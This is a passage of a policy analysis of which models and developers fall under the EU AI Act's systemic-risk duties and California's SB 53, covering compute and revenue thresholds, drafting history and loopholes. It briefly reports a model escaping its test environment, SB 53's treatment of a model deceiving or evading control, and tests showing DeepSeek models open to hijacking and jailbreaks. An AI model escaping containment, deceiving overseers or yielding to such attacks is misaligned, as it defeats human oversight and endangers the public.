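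Specialised models create another gap, because the Act's heavier duties apply only to "general-purpose" models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, which was trained on protein data, meets or exceeds many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk. But the Act also requires "significant generality" and gives little guidance on what that means for biology. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as central to systemic risk, so the Act may leave out some of the models most relevant to those dangers. Newsom's complaint about smaller, specialised models would apply to the European test too, unless the Commission interprets generality broadly.

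The rules on reach are the least settled. Annex XIII presumes a high market impact once a developer has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and it also lists the number of registered end users as a criterion. On a literal reading, a model on a cloud service with 10,000 business customers meets the threshold even if only fifty of them use it, while a freely downloadable model that a million people use without registering might not. Röttger and colleagues avoid both problems by counting actual use and including people who have not registered.

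It is also unclear whether wide reach could make a model a systemic risk without high capability. A recital in the Act presents reach as a separate ground for systemic risk, but the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. Röttger and colleagues argue that the law allows reach to count, and note that the drafters of the code of practice chose to focus on risks from capability. A widely used but mediocre model could therefore meet or fail the test, depending on which passage the Commission follows.

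### What the Commission had done with it by late 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Commission says that in the meantime the AI Office received information from developers and held technical discussions with them about how they assessed and reduced systemic risks. The Office took its first formal step on 29 August 2026, when, according to Mondaq, it sent developers binding requests for information. Some concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

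Much of the agenda then shifted to the incidents during testing. In early November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. These gaps remained even though the companies had signed the code of practice and were dealing directly with a regulator, which is a reason to doubt that a state could run an evaluation trigger mainly on what developers choose to disclose.

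The incidents also raised a question about when the Act applies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. The article also quotes a Commission official, who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would become applicable if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Act would do little to make a developer secure its test environment for an unreleased model, since the rules would apply only after the containment had failed. The early warning that compute provides is much less useful if a developer's duties begin only after release or an accident.

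The public should at least be able to see which models are covered. *Article 52*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. New York's hiring law required no such list, which is one reason researchers could not tell exempt employers from those breaking the rules. With a complete list, an outsider who thought a model belonged on it could ask why it was missing.

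Bommasani and colleagues single out the scientific panel as the part of the design that keeps up with the science, but the panel is very new. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts in June 2026. They helped write the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, and first met in person on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel discussed the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control. It mentions no qualified alert and no model that the Commission had designated from below the 10^25 line. The news item is short, so these omissions are weak evidence. Still, the panel was deciding what to study, and none of its reported work yet tests whether experts can find the small dangerous models that a compute threshold misses.

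## Whom does SB 53 cover, and how was that scope drafted?

A developer's duties under SB 53 depend on whether it exceeds 10^26 operations of training compute and $500 million of annual revenue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), whose president co-led the working group, notes that most of the requirements apply only to developers that exceed both thresholds. A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold has fewer duties, and one that exceeds only the revenue threshold has none, however dangerous its models may be. The European Commission can apply the EU's heavier duties to a model below the EU's compute threshold, but SB 53 gives no California official a similar power.

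### From foundation model to large frontier developer

The Legislature set SB 53's scope with four definitions, each of which depends on the one before. The online archive AGORA has a copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

1. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.
2. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
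3. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train it.
4. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

A model has to meet all three parts of the first definition. One trained only on protein sequences would probably fail, and its developer would have no obligations under SB 53 even if the training took 3 × 10^26 operations. The second definition includes integer operations, so a developer can't lower its total by doing part of the arithmetic with integers.

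The third definition applies before a frontier model exists. A company that begins a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer on the first day, although the model won't pass the threshold until the run is half finished. If the company cancels the run at 3 × 10^25, it has not used the required computing power and no longer intends to, so it seems it would stop being a frontier developer.

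The revenue test covers all of a company's business, not only AI. It also adds the revenue of affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. An AI laboratory with $40 million in sales is therefore a large frontier developer if a company with $3 billion in revenue controls it. Money from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory that had raised $5 billion and sold almost nothing could train the largest model in the world and stay in the lower tier. Because the test uses the previous calendar year, a company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 moves to the higher tier on 1 January 2028.

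### What each tier owes

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties concern "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The table lists the main duties.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report when releasing a new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
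| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without punishing them | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it yearly | No | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to each model's report | No | Yes |
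| Send the Office summaries of risk assessments for internal use, by default every three months | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company | No | Yes |

The lower tier's report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It contains nothing about risk. A company that sells access to a model would probably publish most of the information in the report anyway.

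The fines also differ. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers and mentions none for smaller ones. An employee can still sue a smaller developer for retaliation, but the state has few ways to punish a smaller developer that never publishes its report.

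### How the operations add up

SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or "other material modifications". Suppose a company trains a foundation model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then spends another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The total is

9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26.

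After the first run, the model is 10% below the threshold of 10^26 operations. It becomes a frontier model halfway through the later training, when its total training compute passes that threshold.

The company can become a frontier developer before its model becomes a frontier model. If it planned both stages from the start, it was a frontier developer from the first day of the first run. If it meant to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations and decided on the extra training months later, it became one only when it acted on that decision. It could have released the first version in March without a report, because that version was not a frontier model, but it has to publish one when it releases the improved version in September.

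If the company instead improves the model every quarter with 3 × 10^24 operations, the fourth update brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26. The definition sets no minimum size for a modification. Each update adds about 3%, which is within the 5% margin that the Frontier Model Forum accepts, and a developer that ignored each one on that basis would still report 9 × 10^25 a year later. A running total better fits the rule's purpose, since otherwise a developer could divide any amount of later training into pieces too small to count.

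The rule leaves out some computation that contributes to a model's abilities, with no mention of synthetic data, discarded runs or the compute of a teacher model in distillation. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Curl (2025) warns that a developer could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher and distilling it into a small student with frontier capabilities. He suggests the state may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's.

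The gap is narrower than he implies. If the teacher model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, it is a frontier model even if the company never releases it. A large developer would still need a framework that covered the teacher and would still have to summarize for the state any assessments of the risks from using it internally. It would avoid the report on the student, which is the model the public will use. A company that distils another company's model and trains no large model itself avoids all of these duties.

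### Building on someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Curl thinks the statute seems to count the original developer's compute toward such a company's total. His example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If the compute carries over and Qwen is large enough, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. The trade publication CIO Dive quotes Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown University, who also thought that firms fine-tuning large models in-house might have direct obligations.

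Curl also worries that if a company counts only the compute it adds, application developers such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could offer models at or near the frontier with little oversight.

His argument relies on the counting rule, which determines whether a model is a frontier model. He does not discuss the definition of a frontier developer, which depends on what the person did. A frontier developer must have trained a frontier model and must have "used", or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the compute threshold. Alibaba, not Airbnb, used the computing power that trained Qwen, so on this reading Airbnb's fine-tuned version could be a frontier model without making Airbnb a frontier developer.

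The drafting history supports the narrower reading. When the counting rule first appeared, in July 2025, the bill covered anyone who had trained a sufficiently large foundation model and did not mention what the person had used or intended to use. That wording was in the text by September, when the author narrowed the bill. The law also directs the Department of Technology, in its annual review of the definitions, to aim for developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier". That phrase would be odd if anyone who adjusted a frontier model already counted.

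There is a reasonable argument for the broader reading. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the rule that counts the original training run. The drafters may also have included the added words only to cover unfinished training runs, which have not yet used 10^26 operations and so require a reference to intended compute. Still, "the person has used" is hard to apply to computing that another company did, so the narrower reading seems better.

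The table applies both readings to invented cases in which company B modifies a model that company A trained.

| A's compute | B's added compute | Total | B is a frontier developer if it inherits A's compute | B is a frontier developer if only its own compute counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 2.01 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| 2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
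| 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | No | No |

The first row is the Airbnb case, where the narrower reading gives a sensible result because A is already covered. The second row shows the drawback of that reading. The finished model is above the compute threshold, but neither company used enough computing power to be a frontier developer, so nobody owes any duties for it. Two companies could reach that result by accident or by agreement.

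Curl's compromise would count all of the compute but limit frontier developers to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would cover the case in the second row if B were an AI company, but not Airbnb. Curl admits that companies could argue over the new phrase. The Department of Technology could only recommend the change, so the Legislature would have to pass it.

For many open-weight models, the dispute makes no difference yet. Kimi K2's pre-training took about 3 × 10^24 operations by the informal estimate, so a company building on it would have to add about 9.7 × 10^25 of its own to reach 10^26. The dispute matters once someone publishes the weights of a model trained with close to 10^26 operations or more.

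### How the scope changed during 2025

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), a newsletter on state legislation, describes the early bill as largely a whistleblower measure for workers at AI laboratories. The Senate passed that version in May, so it had not yet voted on general duties for AI developers. In July the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, still criticized the bill's "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", but the bill no longer contained one, so the criticism probably concerned an earlier version.

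The 8 July text introduced the broader law, and MultiState reports that Wiener called it a "working draft". It applied to a "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained or begun to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. The duties covered all of that developer's foundation models, including small ones, though the developer could exclude a model by explaining why it posed no material catastrophic risk.

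The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered this text on 16 July. Its analysis for that hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists amendments that Wiener had agreed to. One added the rule for counting compute used in later training. Another made coverage depend on annual gross revenues above $100 million as well as on compute. The committee presented the revenue test as a response to the working group's warning about using compute alone, and said it would spare smaller startups. The $100 million figure came from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published on 7 July.

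The same amendments deleted a legislative finding that the 10^26 threshold captured "only highly resourced developers". If legislators had been confident of that, they would hardly have needed the revenue test. As an additional condition, the test could only reduce the number of covered developers, so it did nothing about dangerous models below the compute threshold.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained in July that the bill never defined a "frontier" model, and urged Wiener not to "capture all big foundational models". They also argued that he should focus on the model's risk instead of the developer's size, since a small company could build a dangerous model. They cited DeepSeek, as the working group had.

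The Assembly changed the bill again in September. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *California SB 53* (2025), lists new texts on 2 and 5 September. Comparing those dates with the official summaries of each version on CalMatters' page on the bill, *SB 53* (2025), suggests that the 5 September text introduced the two tiers. The earlier September text still used the term "large developer". At the 11 September hearing (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025), the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the bill had returned because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor.

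Of those amendments, the two that matter most for scope raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and exempted models below the compute threshold from the heavier duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists both among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The second matches what the Chamber of Commerce and its allies had requested in July. Nobody in the committee's record asks for the $500 million figure. The business groups objected to judging developers by size at all, both before and after the change. Anthropic's letter of support praised the bill's focus on large companies but did not mention a number.

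The committee described these changes as narrowing the bill, which is true overall but not for every developer. The table shows how each version treats four hypothetical companies, with "full" meaning the heaviest set of duties in that version.

| Training compute and revenue | 8 July | 17 July | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $60 million | Full | None | Basic |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $300 million | Full | Full | Basic |
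| 2 × 10^26 operations, $2 billion | Full | Full | Full |
| 5 × 10^25 operations, $2 billion | None | None | None |

The September amendments helped the $300 million company but imposed some duties on the $60 million company, which had none under the July version because it failed the revenue test. The final version at least requires small developers to report critical safety incidents and protects their safety staff, whose warnings may be more useful to the state than the basic incident report.

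The change in which models the bill covers affects even the largest companies. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue has one model above the compute threshold and releases a smaller one trained with 10^25 operations. Under the July text, it had to report on the smaller model unless it had explained the exclusion. Under the final law, it does not have to report on that model, and the state only encourages it to report incidents involving the model. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

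### Which developers are above the line

Outsiders have to infer which companies SB 53 covers from what companies say about themselves and from estimates of their training runs, because there is no official list. The law does not require a company to register as a frontier developer, announce a large training run or publish its training compute, and neither of the two kinds of model report has to include a compute figure.

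In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would govern "powerful AI systems built by frontier AI developers like Anthropic". It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with safety frameworks similar to its own. The letter is good evidence that Anthropic expected the law to cover it, but weaker evidence about the other three, since a company can have a safety framework without having trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

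That weakness also affects the documents the law requires. Every large frontier developer must publish a framework, but the Legislature's findings acknowledge that the leading companies were already doing so voluntarily before SB 53. A published framework therefore doesn't show that a company has crossed the compute threshold, unless the company says it published the framework to comply. A company without a framework may be below the threshold, earn too little revenue to be covered, or be breaking the law. Researchers faced the same difficulty with New York's hiring law.

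By Epoch AI's estimates, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 were trained with less compute than SB 53's threshold. GPT-4.5 was probably an exception. If it used ten times GPT-4's compute, its total was about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, and training it made OpenAI a frontier developer. That status does not expire, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" such a model. GPT-6 would also be above the threshold if Epoch AI's forecast for it was right.

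GPT-5 is harder to place, because Epoch AI thought it used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did not say whether it exceeded 10^26 operations. It came out before the law took effect, so OpenAI did not have to report on it. But a developer that followed the same method today could release its best model without a report, even while its older, weaker model counted as a frontier model. The developer would still need a framework, but the framework would not have to apply to the model most people were using.

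Missing compute figures, like disputes over how to count compute, matter mainly for models near the 10^26 threshold. If an outside estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, an estimate of 4 × 10^26 means a true total between 2 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26, so the developer is covered. An estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 means a total between 6 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^26, so the developer may or may not be covered. The developers whose coverage is uncertain are therefore those with the most to gain from a favourable counting method.

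Open weights make part of the check easier, because anyone can see how many parameters the model has and work out how much text pre-training would need to reach 10^26 operations. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would need about 1.7 × 10^14 tokens, more than ten times the 15 trillion in the Kimi K2 estimate. An outsider could reasonably conclude that its pre-training had not reached the threshold. Outsiders can learn much less from the weights about the reinforcement learning that follows, which is a growing part of the total.

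Curl notes that Alibaba has not disclosed the compute it used to train Qwen, so neither the companies that build on it nor the officials who enforce SB 53 may know whether it has passed 10^26. If the inheritance reading were correct, a company like Airbnb could have legal duties because of a number it had no way to find out. The narrower reading removes that problem, since every company knows its own training runs. But the state would still receive incident reports from frontier developers, and risk summaries from the large ones, only after those companies had decided for themselves that they were covered.

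## How far does SB 53 follow the report on scope?

Almost everyone who worked on SB 53 described it as the working group's advice put into law. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener announced that the bill "enacts recommendations" of the group. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, called the group's report a "roadmap" and wrote that the law builds on it. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis of the final text, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", but later wrote only that it incorporates some of them.

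In a joint statement included in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the working group's three co-leads wrote that the law "moves us towards the transparency and 'trust but verify' policy principles" of their report. They did not mention thresholds or which companies a law should cover. Newsom also left both subjects out of his signing message, although his main complaint against SB 1047 had been that it chose models by size.

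The praise for transparency is fair, because the law's safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections all have counterparts in the report. The law follows the report much less closely on scope.

| Advice in the report | What SB 53 does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer compute to other measures of cost | Uses 10^26 operations and has no cost test | Followed |
| Use compute, if at all, as an initial filter | Compute decides who enters, but duties begin at once and no later test can end them | Partly followed |
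| Do not use compute alone | Adds a revenue test for the heavier duties; the lighter ones depend on compute alone | Partly followed |
| Avoid general measures of company size, except to protect small firms | Uses revenue, but only for developers above the compute line | Partly followed |
| Build up risk evaluations until they can serve as thresholds | Makes large developers evaluate their models, with no effect on coverage | Partly followed |
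| Do the same for downstream impact | Uses no measure of impact | Not followed |
| Look to the EU's ways of reaching models below the line | Invites voluntary incident reports | Not followed |

### The compute line as a filter

Bommasani and colleagues thought compute figures were easier to compare between developers than dollar costs or data set sizes, and the Legislature agreed on that narrow point. SB 1047 had combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a cost threshold of $100 million. SB 53 keeps the compute threshold and drops the cost threshold, so a fall in computing prices cannot take a model out of the law's scope.

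It is less clear that SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations works as a filter, because a developer that crosses it has duties immediately. Nobody outside the company has to examine the model, and the developer's duties stay the same even if the model passes every test for dangerous capabilities.

In the earlier invented example, 15 of the 40 models above a compute line were dangerous. Suppose developers with more than $500 million in revenue trained 35 of the 40, including 13 dangerous ones, and smaller developers trained the other five, including two dangerous ones.

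| Rule | Heavier duties | Lighter duties | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 35 models, 13 dangerous | 5 models, 2 dangerous | None |
| Compute filter with an accurate examination | 15 models, all dangerous | None | 25 models, all harmless |

Of the 40 models, SB 53 puts the heavier duties on 22 harmless ones and only the lighter duties on two dangerous ones. This happens because it sorts models by who made them, whereas an examination would sort them by what they can do.

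SB 53 doesn't release developers from its heavier duties if their models prove harmless, but this can reasonably be defended. Heim and Koessler, who argued for compute as a filter before the working group did, wanted developers above the threshold mostly to produce information. SB 53 asks for little else, even from the largest developers, who test their models, write up the results and publish a summary. On this view, the heavier duties are how models above the threshold get examined, and the developer of a harmless model only has to do some extra paperwork. SB 1047 would have required far more, including a shutdown capability and a yearly audit.

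The defence is weaker on what a company must do after a bad test result. If a company's own tests show that a model could help someone build a weapon, SB 53 requires the company to do only what it promised in its published framework.

The sharp edge of the line bothers some critics. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, they fear a "regulatory cliff" that would tempt companies to train just below 10^26 operations, or to arrange their business so as to stay under $500 million. The temptation at the compute line is real, but mainly for runs planned close to it. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, trimming a run from 1.05 × 10^26 to 10^26 operations loses

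0.168 × ln(1.05) ≈ 0.008 points,

which is about five days of progress at the frontier. Halving a run of 2 × 10^26 loses 0.168 × ln(2) ≈ 0.12 points, or about two and a half months. Few leading developers would fall that far behind their rivals to avoid publishing a document that most of them publish anyway.

Developers have even less to gain from staying under the revenue threshold. The law counts affiliates' revenue, so moving sales to a sister company doesn't help, and the maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the $500 million threshold.

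### The argument over the revenue test

The lower tier goes against the report's advice not to use compute alone, because it covers developers solely on the basis that their foundation model is above 10^26 operations. For the upper tier, the Legislature added a revenue criterion, which the committee presented as an answer to the working group's warning.

A revenue threshold fits the wording of that warning better than it addresses the reasons for it. A company's revenue doesn't show whether it has better algorithms, uses distillation or does more computing after training, which were among the working group's reasons for distrusting compute. Revenue might give some idea of how widely a company's models are used, since a company with large sales probably has many customers, but those customers may be buying products unrelated to AI.

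SB 53's revenue test can also only exclude developers from its upper tier, whereas the extra criteria in the EU's AI Act can add a model to that law's upper tier.

Revenue is also a property of the developer, and the working group had called general thresholds of that kind "generally undesirable". Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, quoted this passage at length in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. They argued that the bill did too little about the danger from "small but malicious models". In its own discussion of scope, the committee quoted a different paragraph of the report, which warns against relying on a single metric, and did not mention the caution about company size.

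The group's worry about covering huge companies from other industries does not apply to SB 53, because a company's revenue matters only if it meets the compute threshold. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales has no duties under the law unless it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a chain that had done so would be a serious AI developer.

The group also feared that a size test would overlook small developers of powerful models, and SB 53 does conflict with the report here. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $300 million a year does not have to assess the model for catastrophic risk and is not subject to the law's fines.

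DeepSeek was a poor example for the business groups to use, though, because its latest models at the time fell below the compute threshold, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. Singer, one of the report's two lead writers, was giving his own view. If the Legislature had deleted the revenue test, DeepSeek would still have had no obligations under the bill. The groups also wrote that the bill covered models above 10^26 "only if" a company with $500 million in revenue had developed them, which overlooks the bill's lower tier.

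Their argument depends on a developer having spent heavily on computing while earning little. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 costs $100 million, so such a company would probably be relying on investors' money, which can't be common. But at twenty cents the same run costs $20 million, and many more companies with less than $500 million in revenue could pay for it. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will be exempt from the heavier duties under the revenue test unless the Legislature changes the figures.

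The report itself offers the best support for the test, because it accepts a revenue exemption in a law meant to help start-ups. The Legislature had a similar aim, and wrote in the law's opening findings (reproduced by AGORA) of the need to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

The last three words don't justify the revenue test, because the compute threshold already spares companies behind the frontier. The revenue test adds relief for small companies that have trained a frontier model, and the finding gives no reason for that. Anthropic's letter of support doesn't justify this relief either. It praised exemptions for smaller companies that are "less likely to develop powerful models", but every company in the lower tier has trained such a model or started to, at least by the law's own measure.

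SB 53's lighter tier reduces the conflict a little, but it requires small developers to publish a report without requiring them to test anything. It could instead have kept the testing and cut the paperwork.

New York dropped a test that suited the working group's caution better than California's revenue test does. An early text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), on the New York State Senate's website, applied to a "large developer" that had trained a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. This test measured a company's work in AI rather than its general size. It would have covered a laboratory with $60 million in revenue that had spent $150 million on each of two frontier models, a company that California puts in its lower tier. The text also defined "knowledge distillation",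 a term that SB 53 doesn't use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original act covered models above 10^26 operations that had also cost more than $100 million in compute, and the final version takes its definition of covered models from California. The amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a "large frontier developer" with the same $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. From then on, companies whose revenue exempts them from California's heavier duties will also be exempt from New York's.

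### Risk evaluations as a duty

SB 53 first defines which developers count as large frontier developers and then requires them to evaluate their models. If a law instead used risk evaluations as a threshold, test results would determine which developers it covered.

Each company must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds may have several levels. The framework must also cover the safeguards the company applies based on the results, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

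Suppose a large developer commits in writing to restrict access to any model that reaches level two, which it defines as being able to break into a well-defended network without help. If its tests put a new model at level two and it releases the model without restrictions, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million. SB 53 does not require a company with $300 million in revenue to set levels, run tests or restrict access if it trains an identical model. The test result has legal weight only for a large developer, and only because that developer put the level in writing.

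This rewards vagueness, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to take a specific action at a specific score. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that the law does not specify which standards or methods a framework must contain. The law does put some limits on backsliding, since a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Rivals and journalists could then see a company loosen its rules, though they could not stop it.

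Bommasani and colleagues hoped that companies' safety frameworks would first lead to agreement on evaluations, and did not ask lawmakers to make evaluations a trigger immediately. SB 53 moves in that direction by requiring the largest developers to publish and follow their frameworks. Singer and Phillips-Robins call such measures "evidence-generating", and in a few years the published thresholds could show whether the companies' definitions are converging.

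The working group also wanted outside auditors to align companies' measurements. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but the Legislature dropped it. The committee acknowledged that the requirement had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and listed its removal among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Under the final text, a large developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it seems the developer may report that they took no part. The removal was one of many concessions, and the headline of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes the later stages of drafting quite well, though the article also credits the working group with helping to lay the groundwork for the law.

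A year later, in September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of the safety risks of AI systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says it carries out one of the panel's primary recommendations. SB 813 could eventually supply the trusted tests that a capability threshold needs. However, McNerney's announcement covers who should carry out the assessments and does not propose using the results to decide what SB 53 covers.

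### Users and uses

The scope of SB 53 does not depend on downstream impact. The definitions that decide coverage do not mention the number of users, the number of business customers or the kind of decision a model helps to make. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must state the intended uses, but not how many people use it.

How a developer distributes a model has a small effect on what it must report. The developer must publish a report only when it makes the model available to someone else for a purpose other than developing or evaluating it. A company that keeps its model in-house therefore doesn't have to publish one, though a large developer must send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use. A company that sells access to its model must publish the same report as one that lets anyone download the parameters, although that difference affects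 the risk of misuse more than any other difference in release.

SB 53 leaves out user numbers, which is easy to defend under the working group's default rule because the law is about catastrophes. Even Röttger and colleagues, who want regulators to count users, doubted that wide reach alone could cause a catastrophe.

Leaving out the kind of use is harder to justify, because a model in a power station's control room could do enormous damage by mistake. The Legislature dealt with this by narrowing the harms, so that an incident counts as catastrophic only if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. An ordinary malfunction in the power station would probably not qualify, however much damage it did. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 took no account of whether a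 system was used in a high-risk setting, but he signed SB 53, which doesn't either.

Incident reports will give the state some information about impact, but not enough to base a threshold on. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the bar for reporting is considerably higher than in earlier drafts. Developers must report deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm that has already occurred, and deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. They mostly don't have to report near misses or information about ordinary use.

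### Models below the line

The Legislature's findings treat the danger from smaller companies' models, and from models behind the frontier, as a future concern, but some evidence about such models already existed when Newsom signed the law. Singer and Phillips-Robins cite tests by the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, which found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic to hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent, and to jailbreaking, in which a user gets past a model's safeguards. The tests show that a model below the threshold can be easier to misuse than its better-known rivals. They do not show that DeepSeek's models could cause a catastrophe, since weak safeguards matter much less on a model without dangerous abilities.

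SB 53's main provision for these models encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. Read literally, the clause has no effect, because the law defines a critical safety incident by reference to frontier models, so no incident with a smaller model can be one. The drafters presumably meant incidents that would qualify if the model were larger. Even on that reading, the clause addresses only companies that have also trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so it does not apply to companies that make only smaller models.

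The whistleblower provisions go a little further, perhaps by accident. They are in a separate chapter, which defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model. Suppose a company has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another with 10^25. The chapter protects a safety employee who warns the Attorney General that the smaller model poses a catastrophic danger, just as it would if the warning were about the larger one. If the company's largest model had taken only 10^25 operations, the chapter would not protect the warning, and the employee would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

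California has no counterpart to the EU's discretionary powers, which Bommasani and colleagues had described as a more flexible design. Its Department of Technology only makes a yearly recommendation to the Legislature. If a researcher showed in March 2027 that a free model trained with 10^25 operations gave expert help with a biological weapon, the European Commission could at least open a case, even if the developer had grounds to contest it, while in California a legislator would have to introduce a bill.

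## How can the 10^26 line be changed?

Only a new statute can change SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and send recommendations to the Legislature, but it cannot put them into effect. Curl overstates the department's role when he writes that it "can update this definition".

In their eighth principle, Bommasani and colleagues ask policymakers to make sure that both the value and the metric of a threshold can be changed. Lowering 10^26 operations to 3 × 10^25 would change the value, while replacing the operation count with a score on a test of hacking skill would change the metric. They want both changes to be possible whatever metric a law starts with, because technology and society are changing so quickly. Being able to change the metric matters more as compute becomes a worse guide to capability. The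 principle does not specify who should make the changes or by what procedure.

### Advice on updating

Arnold and Bernardo wrote to the working group in their own names, not for the Institute for Law & AI. They called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" because they expected any fixed definition to stop covering the right models before long. They also feared that legislators would leave out provisions for updating unless somebody argued for them. As a warning, they cited SB 1047, claiming that its final draft allowed adjustments only for inflation.

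The criticism is wrong about the 10^26 line, because the bill provided for yearly updates to it. The bill's official digest on the legislative site LegiPlex confirms this. The criticism is fair only for the $100 million cost floor.

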